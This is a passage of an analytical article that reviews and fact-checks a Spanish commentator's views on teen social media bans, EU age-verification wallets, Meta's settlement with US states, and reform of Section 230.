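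She preferred the EU's digital identity wallet, on which she says she has worked, because it could show a QR code confirming only that the holder is over 16. She attributed this to a "zero-knowledge proof", which she described as a trusted third party vouching for the user. More exactly, the third party issues a signed credential, and the proof lets the holder show mathematically that it is genuine and that the age on it is high enough, without revealing the credential. A simpler wallet can hide the date of birth but may present the same signature to every site, which would let sites track the user by comparing records. Neither kind of wallet would stop a teenager from using an older sibling's unlocked phone. Member states have until the end of 2026 to offer the wallet.

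She also welcomed criminal liability for chief executives, though Spain could enforce it only against those who entered the country. Her example was Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, whom French police arrested in 2024.

The ban still needed cabinet approval and a vote in parliament when El Cronista's *Oficial* reported the announcement. By 16 April, Sánchez was calling for European action, according to La Moncloa's *Leaders' meeting on child online safety* (2026). There is no sign that a Spanish ban had become law by December.

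### Whether bans work

Later in 2026, a University of California team questioned the evidence for such bans. Llaneza began her comments in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* with the researchers' interests. Candice Odgers, the senior author, sits on a YouTube advisory committee, and two others have ties to digital health companies. These ties are a reason to read the team's article carefully, but they don't refute it.

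Her objection to the reasoning is better. She argues that the researchers reject existing trials as evidence for bans because the participants were mostly adults, but then rely on the same trials to call the effects small. One of the reviews she mentions found that restricting social media had an average benefit of 0.17 standard deviations. On the usual assumptions, the average person who cut down would feel better than about 57% of those who carried on. This gain is small, and it is weak evidence of how restrictions would affect fourteen-year-olds.

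José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, agreed with the team's conclusions but conceded that their method was weak. He thought regulating how platforms work might do more good than a ban, which could cut some teenagers off from people who support them.

Llaneza thinks bans are inadequate on their own but worth including among other measures. In her view, precaution requires reasonable signs of harm, a proportionate response and no proven alternative. The last condition is easy to meet here because nobody has properly tested the alternatives on adolescents either. By the same reasoning, a government could start by banning infinite scrolling and let teenagers keep their accounts.

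She found the article less convincing than a March 2026 court case in which a Los Angeles jury ruled against Meta and YouTube over designs that encouraged addiction in minors. The verdict is evidence of harm, but the jury wasn't deciding whether a ban would help.

### Meta's settlement with US states

Llaneza was equally sceptical when Meta settled a lawsuit over teenagers with 47 states and four other US jurisdictions. In her article for Science Media Centre Spain, *With Meta’s deal, the ones who stand to gain are the lawyers*, she puts the guaranteed payment at 12.1 to 12.7 billion dollars over ten years, with more due if TikTok and YouTube adopt equivalent measures and pay equal amounts. She equates the lower figure with 18% of Meta's 2025 profit, though her own numbers make it 20%. Her more striking comparison, that each yearly instalment of 1.27 billion dollars is about a week's profit,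 is correct. Spreading the payments also helps Meta, because at 5% interest they are worth only about 10 billion dollars today.

The settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined and blocks their access between midnight and six. Meta must also hide reaction counts and offer a feed without personalised recommendations. Most of the duties last ten years, but Meta committed to the two-hour limit, the night block and the annual audit for only five. Llaneza infers that these three cost Meta the most.

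She also objects that parents can lift the two-hour limit, which lets Meta blame families if children stay hooked. But evidence in her own article suggests the limit may work better than she expects. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that earlier safety tools failed because users had to switch them on, and only 1.8% of teenagers used the "Take a Break" reminder. The new limit applies unless a parent removes it, so the same inertia should keep it in place for many teenagers.

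Her distrust is based on Meta's record. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fined the company $5 billion and ordered it to run a twenty-year privacy programme. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of repeated breaches and sought to stop it from making money from children's data, but that case has stalled. Meta's advertising revenue nearly tripled between 2019 and 2025. Llaneza concludes that the order did not change the company's business model, although revenue alone can't show how Meta's handling of data changed.

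She thinks three stronger measures would have had more effect. The first is personal liability for Mark Zuckerberg, who controls about 61% of Meta's votes. The second is the break-up of Meta, which a US court refused in November 2025. The third is repeal or reform of Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and which was still in force when she wrote. She traces the law to a 1959 Supreme Court case about a bookseller, and she correctly describes the principle that a shop cannot read every book it sells. She says the bookseller was from San Francisco and was fined for selling *Lolita*, but he was from Los Angeles and the novel was *Sweeter Than Life*.

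Llaneza argues that platforms now have AI that can read everything, and that they choose what each user sees. In 2024 a US appeals court accepted part of this argument in a case against TikTok, holding that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and fell outside the legal shield for content posted by users. Spain's LSSI already makes a similar distinction, protecting a host only while its role is passive.
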